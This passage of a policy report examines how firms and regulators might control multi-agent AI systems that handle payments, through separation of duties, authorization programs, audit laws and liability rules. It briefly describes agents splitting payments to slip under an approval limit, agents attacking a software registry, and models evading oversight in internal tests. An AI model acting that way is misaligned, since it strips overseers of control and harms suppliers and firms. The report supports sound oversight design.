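Even properly separated agents can produce a forbidden result together. Suppose the records agent may update a supplier's phone number without approval, because a wrong phone number alone loses no money. Before approving a new bank account, a person must phone the supplier on the number in the file. A thief emails a new phone number in March, which the agent records, and a new bank account in April. The person follows the procedure but reaches the thief, because the number in the file is now the thief's, and approves the change.

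A payment limit can fail in a similar way. If the payment preparer is allowed to split an invoice into instalments, it can turn a $90,000 payment into two of $45,000, and neither goes to a person for approval. It might do this simply because smaller payments go through faster, without intending to evade the limit.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) classifies such cases as one of six ways in which controls on single agents fail to control the system as a whole. The researchers work at the Spanish bank Santander, but the paper describes a research proposal, not a system the bank uses.

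They also prove that every agent can pass its own check while the group breaks a rule about outcomes. In their example, a lending agent scores each applicant by estimating creditworthiness and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Two equally creditworthy applicants each have an estimate of 70, and the pass mark is 60. The applicant with a long credit history loses 5 points for uncertainty and passes with 65, while the one with a short history loses 15 and fails with 55. The agent passes its check because it always treats equal scores equally, but the lender turns away more people with short histories. Similarly, an order matcher that is less sure about suppliers with few past invoices would reject small and new suppliers more often.

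A consultancy paper, *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026), describes a technology company with agents on four software platforms. One agent closed sales, another recorded the revenue, a third bought outside services, and a fourth updated commissions. Each agent's permissions passed review. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 sales on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned. No platform had shown a conflict, because each had access only to its own part of the transaction.

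Acciarri and Sullivan don't name the company, and they work for PwC, which sells help with such problems. Their case is therefore better evidence of how the problem can arise than of how common it is. They recommend judging separation of duties across the whole transaction instead of within each platform, using one transaction number throughout.

Doing this by hand soon becomes impossible. If a job can pass through any of five agents, each at most once, it can take 325 different routes. With ten agents, there are almost ten million. Software can search a list of permissions for any route that leads from an outside message to a payment without independent approval, and it doesn't have to try each route separately. But it can only use what is on the list, so it would catch the thief with the phone number only if somebody had recorded that the approval of bank accounts depends on that number.

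### Checks outside the model

Ordinary software can restore some of the lost independence. A persuasive letter can't change the result of a program that compares two account numbers, and the program's errors are unrelated to a language model's.

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, design a system on this principle. An agent may propose a payment but has no standing power to make one. A separate program checks the proposal against the agent's identity, the current policy, the limits and any approval it needs. If the proposal passes, the program issues a signed, single-use permission for that exact payment. The software that contacts the bank checks the permission again. The permission no longer works if someone changes the recipient after the approval or tries to use it twice.

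The study compared three arrangements on 48 invented cases from treasury, trade finance, lending and investment. Thirty-six were unauthorised actions, with faults such as an excessive amount, a substituted recipient or a missing approval, and eight were valid. The other four tested whether the system detected that a service it had paid for never arrived, and it did each time.

| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions accepted | Valid actions accepted |
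|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Basic checks in the software that coordinates the agents | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| A separate program issues single-use permission | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The researchers used no live language model, and they built the separate program specifically to stop these kinds of action. The result of zero therefore confirms that the program works as designed, not that it would stop every attack on a real firm. Eight valid cases are also too few to show how often it would block legitimate work.

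For the manufacturer, such a program could enforce most of the rules in the table. It could refuse any payment to an account that no person had approved, and it could add up instalments before applying the $50,000 limit. It would then matter less whether the payment preparer and the payment releaser used different models, because the program would reject a miscopied account number.

The program can't tell whether an invoice is genuine or whether a rejection is fair. It would also accept the thief's bank account, since a person approved it. Gong and colleagues accept that people still have to set the rules and take responsibility for them. Whoever can edit the program's rules can also bypass it, so the manufacturer would have to separate that duty as well.

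### What supervisors have said about agents

Financial supervisors started to address AI agents directly in late 2025. In November, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk that covered agents. In December, FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that agents might exceed their authority or act without a person's approval, and reminded firms that existing rules apply whatever technology they use.

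The US model-risk guidance revised in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI as new and fast-changing, though it might have been the natural place for rules on agents. It isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that agents remain subject to the general expectation that banks manage their risks. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked in May whether its AI guidance was "fit for the future", according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

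By October, American supervisors were asking banks how they limit their agents, who approves the agents' actions, whether the bank can trace decisions, and how it would shut the agents down. This comes from a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, published in Khaleej Times as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Such questions give banks a reason to prepare answers even if no rule specifies what the answers should be.

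The OCC then gave its examiners a framework for agents on 4 November. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework has 16 components, and the OCC (2026) lists human approval, internal audit and independent challenge among them. Several of its ideas match the needs of the purchasing system:

- The consequences of an agent's actions matter more than how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* reports.
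- Human overseers need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A clerk with thirty seconds per payment has the authority but not the ability.
- A bank may treat an action outside an agent's approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes this point, which would cover a records agent that starts sending payment reminders nobody asked for.

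The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC mostly wrote about what a bank "may" or "could" do. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) says that departing from the framework does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice from examiners to correct a problem. A bank is still responsible if its agent breaks existing law on payments, lending or money laundering.

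The OCC's framework may still change what banks do, because examiners will have it on hand during examinations. How much it changes depends on what examiners can do about the weaknesses they find. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked the bank regulators to rescind policy changes that she says curb examiners' powers. It also reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation is asking for comments on its technology examinations, partly because of agents, and that the agency stresses it doesn't want to deter banks from trying new tools.

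Most of the binding rules in finance are older ones, which apply whether a person or an agent makes the trade, payment or accounting entry. Newer US statements about agents are advice, questions and requests for comment.

### Firms without an examiner

If the manufacturer is listed in the US, section 404 already covers its purchasing agents, because their payments end up in its accounts. Its managers would have to assess the controls on those agents, and its auditor might test them. But the section protects investors from misleading accounts. A $12,000 invoice that the order matcher wrongly rejects won't noticeably change the accounts of a company with $200 million in sales, so the auditor has no reason to look for it.

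A private manufacturer has no such duty. Its bank may be the nearest thing it has to a supervisor. Many banks already let business customers require two people to approve a transfer. A bank could insist on this for new accounts, much as a broker controls the limits on its customers' orders. However, the bank sees only two logins and can't tell whether they belong to two people or to two copies of one model under the same manager.

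A general law on separation of duties would face the same difficulty and would lack the institutions that finance relies on. A bank needs a licence, which its supervisor can restrict or withdraw, and examiners inspect it regularly. Licensing and examining every firm with a few AI agents would cost far more than it saved. A narrower law could cover only a few actions, such as changing bank details and making large payments, and exempt firms like the bakery, whose agents can spend very little.

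Such a law would also need to define independence. If it required only two agents, firms could run the same model twice, and even a rule requiring two models might accept a pair that makes the same mistakes. Firms would find it harder to comply in name only if the law required a test with planted forgeries. Suppose a tester plants 50 forged invoices and each agent, checking them separately, misses five. If the agents' errors were unrelated, both would miss the same invoice about 0.5 times per test on average. If they miss the same five, the second agent has caught no forgeries that the first missed. A test this small can only expose strong overlap, and someone other than the manufacturer's purchasing manager would have to choose the forgeries.

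For rejected invoices, lending law is a better model than separation of duties. An American lender that rejects an application generally has to tell the applicant the main reasons or how to get them. A similar rule could require the manufacturer to tell the machine shop that its invoice was rejected because of a rounding difference in the sales tax, and to name a person who can correct the decision. The shop could then call that person instead of waiting for an examiner to find the error.

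## What can audit requirements compel?

An audit requirement can make a firm separate its agents' logins, record what they do and have a person approve large payments, because an outsider can check the records of each. It is much less effective at making that person review the payments carefully. The strictest American audit law applies only to developers of the largest AI models, so it would not cover the manufacturer with the five purchasing agents.

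### How an audit duty works

An audit duty combines a stated requirement, evidence the firm must keep, an independent examiner and a consequence for failing. Suppose a law bans any agent from both preparing and releasing the same payment. A manufacturer would have to keep its permission lists and payment logs. Once a year, an auditor would search these records for payments that a single login had prepared and released, and a regulator could fine the manufacturer for each one.

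If the law sets no requirement of its own, the auditor can only check whether the firm followed the firm's policy, and the firm can pass by writing an undemanding one. If the firm has no duty to keep evidence, it can delete an embarrassing log.

The fine also has to be large enough. In the earlier example, human approval of supplier changes and large payments leaves the manufacturer $300,000 a year worse off. If an auditor were certain to notice that approval was missing, a yearly fine above $300,000 would make the manufacturer adopt it. If the auditor would notice only half the time, the fine would have to exceed $600,000.

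### Auditing the purchasing system

Access rights are the easiest safeguard to check. The auditor gets the list of permissions from the bank portal, not from the manufacturer's description. The auditor then tries to release a test payment with the payment preparer's login, which the portal should block.

Logs take more care to audit, because someone who reads only the log can't see that an entry is missing. So the auditor starts from the bank statement, picks some payments and looks for the invoice, the match and the approval behind each one. With a sample of 60 payments, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one unapproved payment if 5% lack approval, but only a 26% chance if 0.5% do. Software can run simple checks, such as comparing the two logins, on all of the roughly 150,000 payments the manufacturer makes each year.

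A wrongly rejected invoice does not appear on the bank statement. To find one, the auditor would have to ask suppliers what they had sent and compare their answers with the log. Financial auditors already write to suppliers to confirm what a company owes them, and a similar letter to the machine shop would reveal its three rejected invoices.

A log of human approvals records who approved each payment and when. If someone approved 40 payments in four minutes, they didn't read them properly, but a reviewer who spent two minutes on each may have been doing something else. Auditors can get better evidence by planting forged invoices, though a small test leaves a wide margin of error. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 forgeries might catch anywhere from about 68% to 99% in the long run, and will probably be more careful than usual if the auditor announces the test.

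How the agents behave together is the hardest thing to audit. The auditor can check whether the manufacturer tested all five agents together, which models it used, and whether it fixed the faults it found. But those results may no longer hold once the developer updates a model.

Sometimes the auditor can avoid this problem by checking outcomes. If the manufacturer rejects 2% of invoices from large suppliers and 11% of those from small ones, the auditor can ask for an explanation without knowing which agent caused the difference. But a law would have to make fair treatment of suppliers part of the audit. British law comes close by making large companies publish how long they take to pay.

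### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates some AI systems according to their use. High-risk uses include choosing between job applicants and deciding whether a person is creditworthy. The high-risk rules would cover a group of agents that sorts and ranks job applications, but not the purchasing system, because paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses.

Three of the Act's articles correspond to safeguards on such a group:

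- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. It does not mention messages between agents, though without them an investigator might be unable to explain why the system rejected someone.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.
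- Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Providers (roughly, developers) and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is much longer than the 30 days in the earlier example of a manufacturer's error records. But an applicant who first suspects unfair treatment after a year may find that the logs have been deleted.

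Under the EU AI Act, a firm that builds its own hiring system from several agents can count as both a provider and a deployer, even if it bought every model from someone else. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also applies to providers based elsewhere that sell their systems in the EU.

For most high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system before selling it, without an outside auditor. Authorities can demand the documents and logs later. They can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

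The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, 2026).

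### Illinois and New York

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, compare its law with those in California and New York, which impose other safety duties on developers but no yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

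The developer writes much of the standard it has to meet. It must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The auditor then checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on the framework, including the requirement to follow it. An auditor can fault a developer for skipping a test it promised to run monthly, but would find that hard if the developer had promised to run tests when it considered them appropriate.

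Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, because outsiders can compare them and the developer must justify any important change within 30 days. Such a rule would have made Anthropic explain publicly why it dropped its promise to pause, but would not have stopped it from dropping the promise.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may forbid copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a copy with trade secrets and security details removed. It may remove the same details from the copy it sends to state officials.

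The Illinois General Assembly capped fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For any company that must be audited, the first fine is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue. If a safeguard costs $10 million a year, a developer would save money by omitting it and paying the fine, unless it lost customers because of the published report.

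New York's law will take effect earlier, on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a similar framework, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, and a summary of how far outside evaluators took part in the developer's risk assessments. A developer could apparently meet the last requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators took part.

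The original version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly audit, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that this brought New York into line with California's law on frontier developers, which has no audit requirement either. California's own policy working group had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

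### California's rules for auditors

California has started by regulating auditors. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one. A company might still want to, because a court considering harm from an AI system may take an audit into account, though it cannot treat the audit as conclusive.

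From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law to register first. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also requires auditors to keep their evidence for ten years and list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration.

Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws prepare for future audit requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

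### Do the laws reach firms that assemble agents?

| Law | Whom it binds | Independent examiner | Main start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses | Usually none before sale, but authorities can inspect | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the largest models, with the audit only for those above $500 million in revenue | Yearly auditor | 1 January 2028 for audits |
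| New York RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | None required | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | The state agency, and auditors that seek designation | Available, but no company has to hire one | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of AI controls needed to comply with state law | Sets rules for the auditor but requires no audit | 1 January 2029 |

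The new American audit duty therefore does not cover nearly any firm that assembles agents from other companies' models. New York's law has the same limit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. A manufacturer with $2 billion in sales would be outside both laws unless it trained a huge model itself.

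Auditing the developer does little for the manufacturer's suppliers. In both states, a catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The $2 million theft in the earlier example is one five-hundredth of the property damage threshold.

However, the Illinois act does cover some very large multi-agent systems, those that developers run themselves. The act requires a developer's framework to address the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor all internal tests, an auditor could have reported that the July tests ran without it.

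Some older American rules also apply to companies that deploy AI, including the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirements for larger listed companies. California's privacy regulations will require cybersecurity audits of some businesses that handle many consumers' data, with the first reports due in April 2028. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias and to publish a summary.

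The New York City rule shows that audit requirements can be hard to enforce. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the audits of 391 employers and found only 18. The law lets employers judge whether their tool influences decisions enough to need an audit, so the researchers could not tell how many were breaking it. A law covering agents that move money would be easier to enforce if it applied to any agent with access to a bank account, because the firm's bank could confirm that access.

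### Passing an audit without being safe

Critics of audits worry that firms will produce documents for the auditor and change little else. In September 2013, auditors certified that Target, an American retailer, met the payment card industry's security standard. Two months later, thieves who had entered through a contractor's login began stealing the details of about 40 million cards. Target's security software raised alerts, but staff did not act on them in time.

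One case does not show that certificates are useless, and the objection is weaker for some safeguards than for others. If the bank portal blocks the payment preparer's login, the safeguard is in place, whatever the firm's motive. Human approval is much easier to fake, so a law could require firms to report how many planted forgeries their reviewers catch, instead of requiring a written policy on careful review.

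### Auditors whom the firm pays

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the results. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

AB 1405 addresses other conflicts of interest by barring auditors from assessing their own work or seeking a job with the company during the audit. It also excludes anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but lawmakers removed that ban, so an auditor could start work there soon after finishing a favourable report.

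An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter how auditors are paid. Polluting factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the state regulator and 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited also cut their pollution.

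The trial changed several things together, so it can't show which mattered most. An audit is also harder to check when it covers how carefully a clerk read an invoice in March, because nobody can repeat that measurement as a second engineer can re-measure a chimney. Still, the result suggests that banning payment for a favourable report is not enough, and neither Illinois nor California assigns auditors or pays them centrally.

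### No agreed test for groups of agents

AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and the Illinois law refers to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither law specifies how to test agents working together. Without a written standard for auditors to apply, a company could look for an auditor with an easy test, and two companies with clean reports might have passed very different tests.

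Kurshan and colleagues argue that periodic reviews, such as yearly audits, are too slow for agents in finance. They propose continuous monitoring, including regulator-run software that would receive anonymised data from many firms. This could reveal patterns that no single firm's auditor would see, such as agents at different firms pushing prices up together. But it would be expensive and would put many firms' sensitive data in one place.

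Before a complete standard exists, lawmakers could require audits of access rights, logs and approval records, which auditors already know how to check. For how agents behave together, they could require the firm to run its own tests and the auditor to publish the method and its limits. Illinois already requires the audit report to describe its methodology. Published methods would let other auditors copy the good tests and point out those that are too easy to pass.

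### The cost to small firms

Much of an audit's cost doesn't depend on the firm's size, as with audits of financial controls at listed companies. A $30,000 audit, for example, would cost the manufacturer half as much as its scoped credentials do each year. The bakery's agents can spend at most $500 a day, so a thief would have to go undetected for 60 days to steal $30,000.

Exempting firms below a certain revenue, as Illinois does, would spare the bakery, but a small firm can run agents that move large sums. A payment company with 20 employees might send out $50 million a month. A threshold based on how much the agents can pay out would exempt the bakery and still cover the payment company.

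Small firms could also share part of the cost. If a platform vendor paid $300,000 for an audit of its permission system and logs, and passed the cost on equally to 200 customers, each would pay $1,500. Each customer would still need a short check of its own settings, because the vendor's audit can't show whether a particular customer gave its invoice reader access to the bank portal.

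## Can liability make firms pay for harm their agents do to others?

Liability can lead a firm to install a costly safeguard only if victims usually sue and win and the firm has enough money to pay them. The manufacturer would have to expect to pay for half of the outsiders' losses for human approval to be worth its cost, but it will probably pay for far less. The EU's new product liability rules make some cases easier to prove, but they don't cover unpaid invoices.

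### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was careless. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion at the US Congress about rogue agents and lists what a victim generally has to show: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove the injury and its cause, but not that the firm was careless.

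Suppose the purchasing agents cost outsiders $800,000 a year without human approval of supplier changes and large payments, and $200,000 with it, a difference of $600,000 as in the earlier example. If every case reached court, both strict liability and negligence would lead the manufacturer to require approval. Under strict liability, approval would cut its damages from $800,000 to $200,000. Under negligence, a manufacturer that required approval would owe no damages, because a court would not expect it to spend another $900,000 checking every remaining payment.

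Strict liability and negligence differ in whether they lead a firm to use agents at all. Suppose that, after paying for approval, the manufacturer saves $150,000 a year by using agents instead of clerks, and that clerks would cause none of the remaining $200,000 in harm. Society would be $50,000 better off with the clerks. The manufacturer would bring them back under strict liability, but under negligence it would keep the agents and the suppliers would bear the loss.

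Negligence also requires a judge to decide which precautions are reasonable, and there is little settled practice for agents. A judge might accept an agent that releases payments as an independent check on the agent that prepares them, without realising that both run on the same model. Strict liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm.

### How often the firm has to pay

Let *q* be the share of outsiders' losses that the manufacturer ends up paying. Human approval costs it $400,000 a year and saves it $100,000 of its own losses, so approval pays for itself when

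100,000 + 600,000*q* ≥ 400,000,

which means that *q* must be at least 0.5. If *q* is 0.2, approval saves the manufacturer only $220,000, and it will do without.

Courts could make up for a low *q* by awarding more than the victim lost. If *q* is 0.2, damages of 2.5 times the loss would bring the manufacturer's expected saving back to $400,000. But many legal systems reserve such awards for serious misconduct or don't allow them, and the firm still has to be able to pay.

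Limited assets raise a firm's threshold by capping what it can lose. Suppose a payment company with 20 employees has the same costs and savings as the manufacturer, but outsiders' expected loss of $600,000 a year comes from a 3% yearly chance of one $20 million theft, which approval would prevent.

| Assets (invented figures) | Most the company can expect to pay per year | *q* needed for approval to pay |
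|---|---|---|
| $20 million or more | $600,000 | 0.50 |
| $16 million | $480,000 | 0.63 |
| $12 million | $360,000 | 0.83 |
| $10 million | $300,000 | 1.00 |
| $5 million | $150,000 | No *q* is high enough |

With $10 million, the company would require approval only if it were certain to be caught. With less, liability alone could not persuade it to. The manufacturer's case is different because it causes many small losses and could afford to compensate each victim. A firm can also reduce the most it can be made to pay by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets. For a very large developer, the hope of a government bailout can have a similar effect, which Trout calls "charity hazard".

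### Why few losses reach the firm

A victim has to get through several steps before the manufacturer pays. Suppose 60% of victims, weighted by their losses, learn that an agent caused the harm. Of those, 40% sue, half of those who sue can show which company was responsible, and 70% of those can prove that it was careless. Then *q* is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.08, and approval would save the manufacturer only about $50,000 in damages. To reach a *q* of 0.5, each of the four chances would have to be about 84%.

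These figures are invented, but several features of multi-agent systems keep the real ones low. Most obviously, one failure can have causes at several companies. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* lists the companies that build the model, the tools around it, the platform and the cloud service, as well as the business that uses the agent. When the invoice reader makes up an order number, three companies can blame each other, because the developer's model produced the guess, the platform passed it on as plain text, and the manufacturer failed to require a "not found" option.

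Agents can also start other agents. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches several helper agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The victim can't sue the agents because they have no legal standing. The user can say the request was harmless, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

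Tracing an attack can be hard even for experts. In May 2026, someone attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, and its operators had to stop accepting new users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI said it was investigating. A two-person machine shop has no researchers to trace an attack, and the firm it suspects may not have complete records.

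Victims may not sue even when they know who harmed them. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive said he had no plans to sue OpenAI, although OpenAI had admitted that its agents carried out the attack. A supplier harmed by a customer's agents may keep quiet to avoid losing the customer, even when the claim is large enough to justify a lawyer's fee.

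Contracts then move the loss between companies. Dickinson Wright describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The machine shop never agreed to those terms, so it can still sue the provider. But the manufacturer did agree, so it will struggle to recover money from the provider, which then has less reason to fix faults. In Tsoy's model, moving liability between provider and customer changes only the fees. That is less likely to hold when the customer is a small firm that can't negotiate the terms or pay the damages.

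### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes companies strictly liable for defective products, including software that they put on the market from 9 December 2026. The software covered includes AI systems and cloud services, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

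Several of the directive's rules address the difficulties of suing over a multi-agent system:

- When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim all of it from any one of them.
- A contract can't limit the victim's claim, whatever the companies have agreed among themselves.
- Once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form.
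- If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The defendant can try to disprove either presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, although countries may remove that defence.

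Suppose a pharmacy buys a system of agents that prepares prescriptions, and a patient falls ill after one agent changes a dose. The patient could sue the company that sold the system, and also the model's developer if the model was defective. If the seller refused to hand over its logs, the court would presume a defect. The pharmacy might be liable if it had built the system for its own use.

The machine shop would get nothing under these rules. The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data used solely for work. A thief who diverts a supplier's payment or an agent that rejects a valid invoice causes none of the listed kinds of damage. The directive therefore hardly raises *q* for the purchasing system.

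Member states must also write the directive into national law. With less than four months left before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany followed in October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also demand evidence from suppliers and software providers that are not being sued, so a victim might obtain a platform vendor's logs. But the vendor can withhold trade secrets, and the presumption of a defect applies only to the defendant.

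In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped with claims outside the product rules. It would have let courts presume that an AI system had caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, one of the parliament's committees considered the proposal premature and unnecessary, and the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025. Claims outside the product rules still depend on national law. In Malta, for example, proving that an AI system malfunctioned and who is responsible requires complex case-by-case analysis (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

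Britain is considering similar product rules. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to treat software and AI as products and to presume a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, but the Commission's final report isn't due until late 2027.

### Courts and laws in North America

The best-known ruling on a firm's AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A man booked a flight after his grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced fare afterwards. The airline then refused it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded him $650.88, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

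The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts, and the victim was a customer who knew exactly what the chatbot had told him. It still shows why the manufacturer is unlikely to escape a claim by blaming the order matcher. If the shop's invoice was valid, the manufacturer owes the money under their contract, whether a person or software rejected it. But the contract may let the manufacturer reject any invoice with a discrepancy. The shop's unpaid employees would have to sue for negligence, and courts rarely award negligence damages to strangers whose loss is purely financial.

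California has turned part of the reasoning in *Moffatt* into law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was partly at fault. Those may be its best arguments in a dispute over five agents from several vendors, even without the ban.

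Plaintiffs have also tried to hold vendors liable for what their customers do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued Workday, which supplies employers with application-screening software. The court let their discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' legal agent, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II*. The ruling suggests that a vendor can sometimes be liable for how its software is used, though it doesn't establish that Workday discriminated.

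American law on agents that break into computers is less settled. The main federal law against hacking requires intent, and The Indian Express reported in August that no court had decided how to judge intent when a program acts without a person's direction. On 5 August, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under that law against Perplexity, whose agents had entered customers' Amazon accounts. The agents were working for the account holders, so the ruling is of little help in judging an agent that nobody told to break in. In October, two senators announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that would expose those who build or run such agents to civil and criminal liability.

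### Do lawsuits encourage firms to keep records?

A firm's incentive to keep logs that victims could use against it depends partly on how courts treat missing logs. Suppose a firm faces 20 claims a year of $50,000 each and is at fault in 12 of them. Without logs, victims can prove only six claims, and the firm pays $300,000. With complete logs, they could prove all 12, and the firm would pay $600,000. If courts presumed fault whenever a firm had no log, victims might win 18 claims, or $900,000, and keeping logs would save the firm $300,000. Leaving aside storage costs and the logs' other uses, a firm gains from keeping logs if it is at fault in a smaller share of claims than it would lose without logs.

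Some courts already penalise firms for failing to produce evidence. Air Canada argued that its fare rules limited its liability but didn't produce the relevant part, and the tribunal drew an adverse inference, according to Mondaq's *AI Negligence*. The new EU rules also seem to be pushing firms to keep evidence. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to preserve evidence about safety and decision-making in a form they can easily retrieve. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, told a German parliamentary hearing that firms would also have a reason to disclose evidence before a trial, because good records can persuade a victim to drop a hopeless case, according to the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026).

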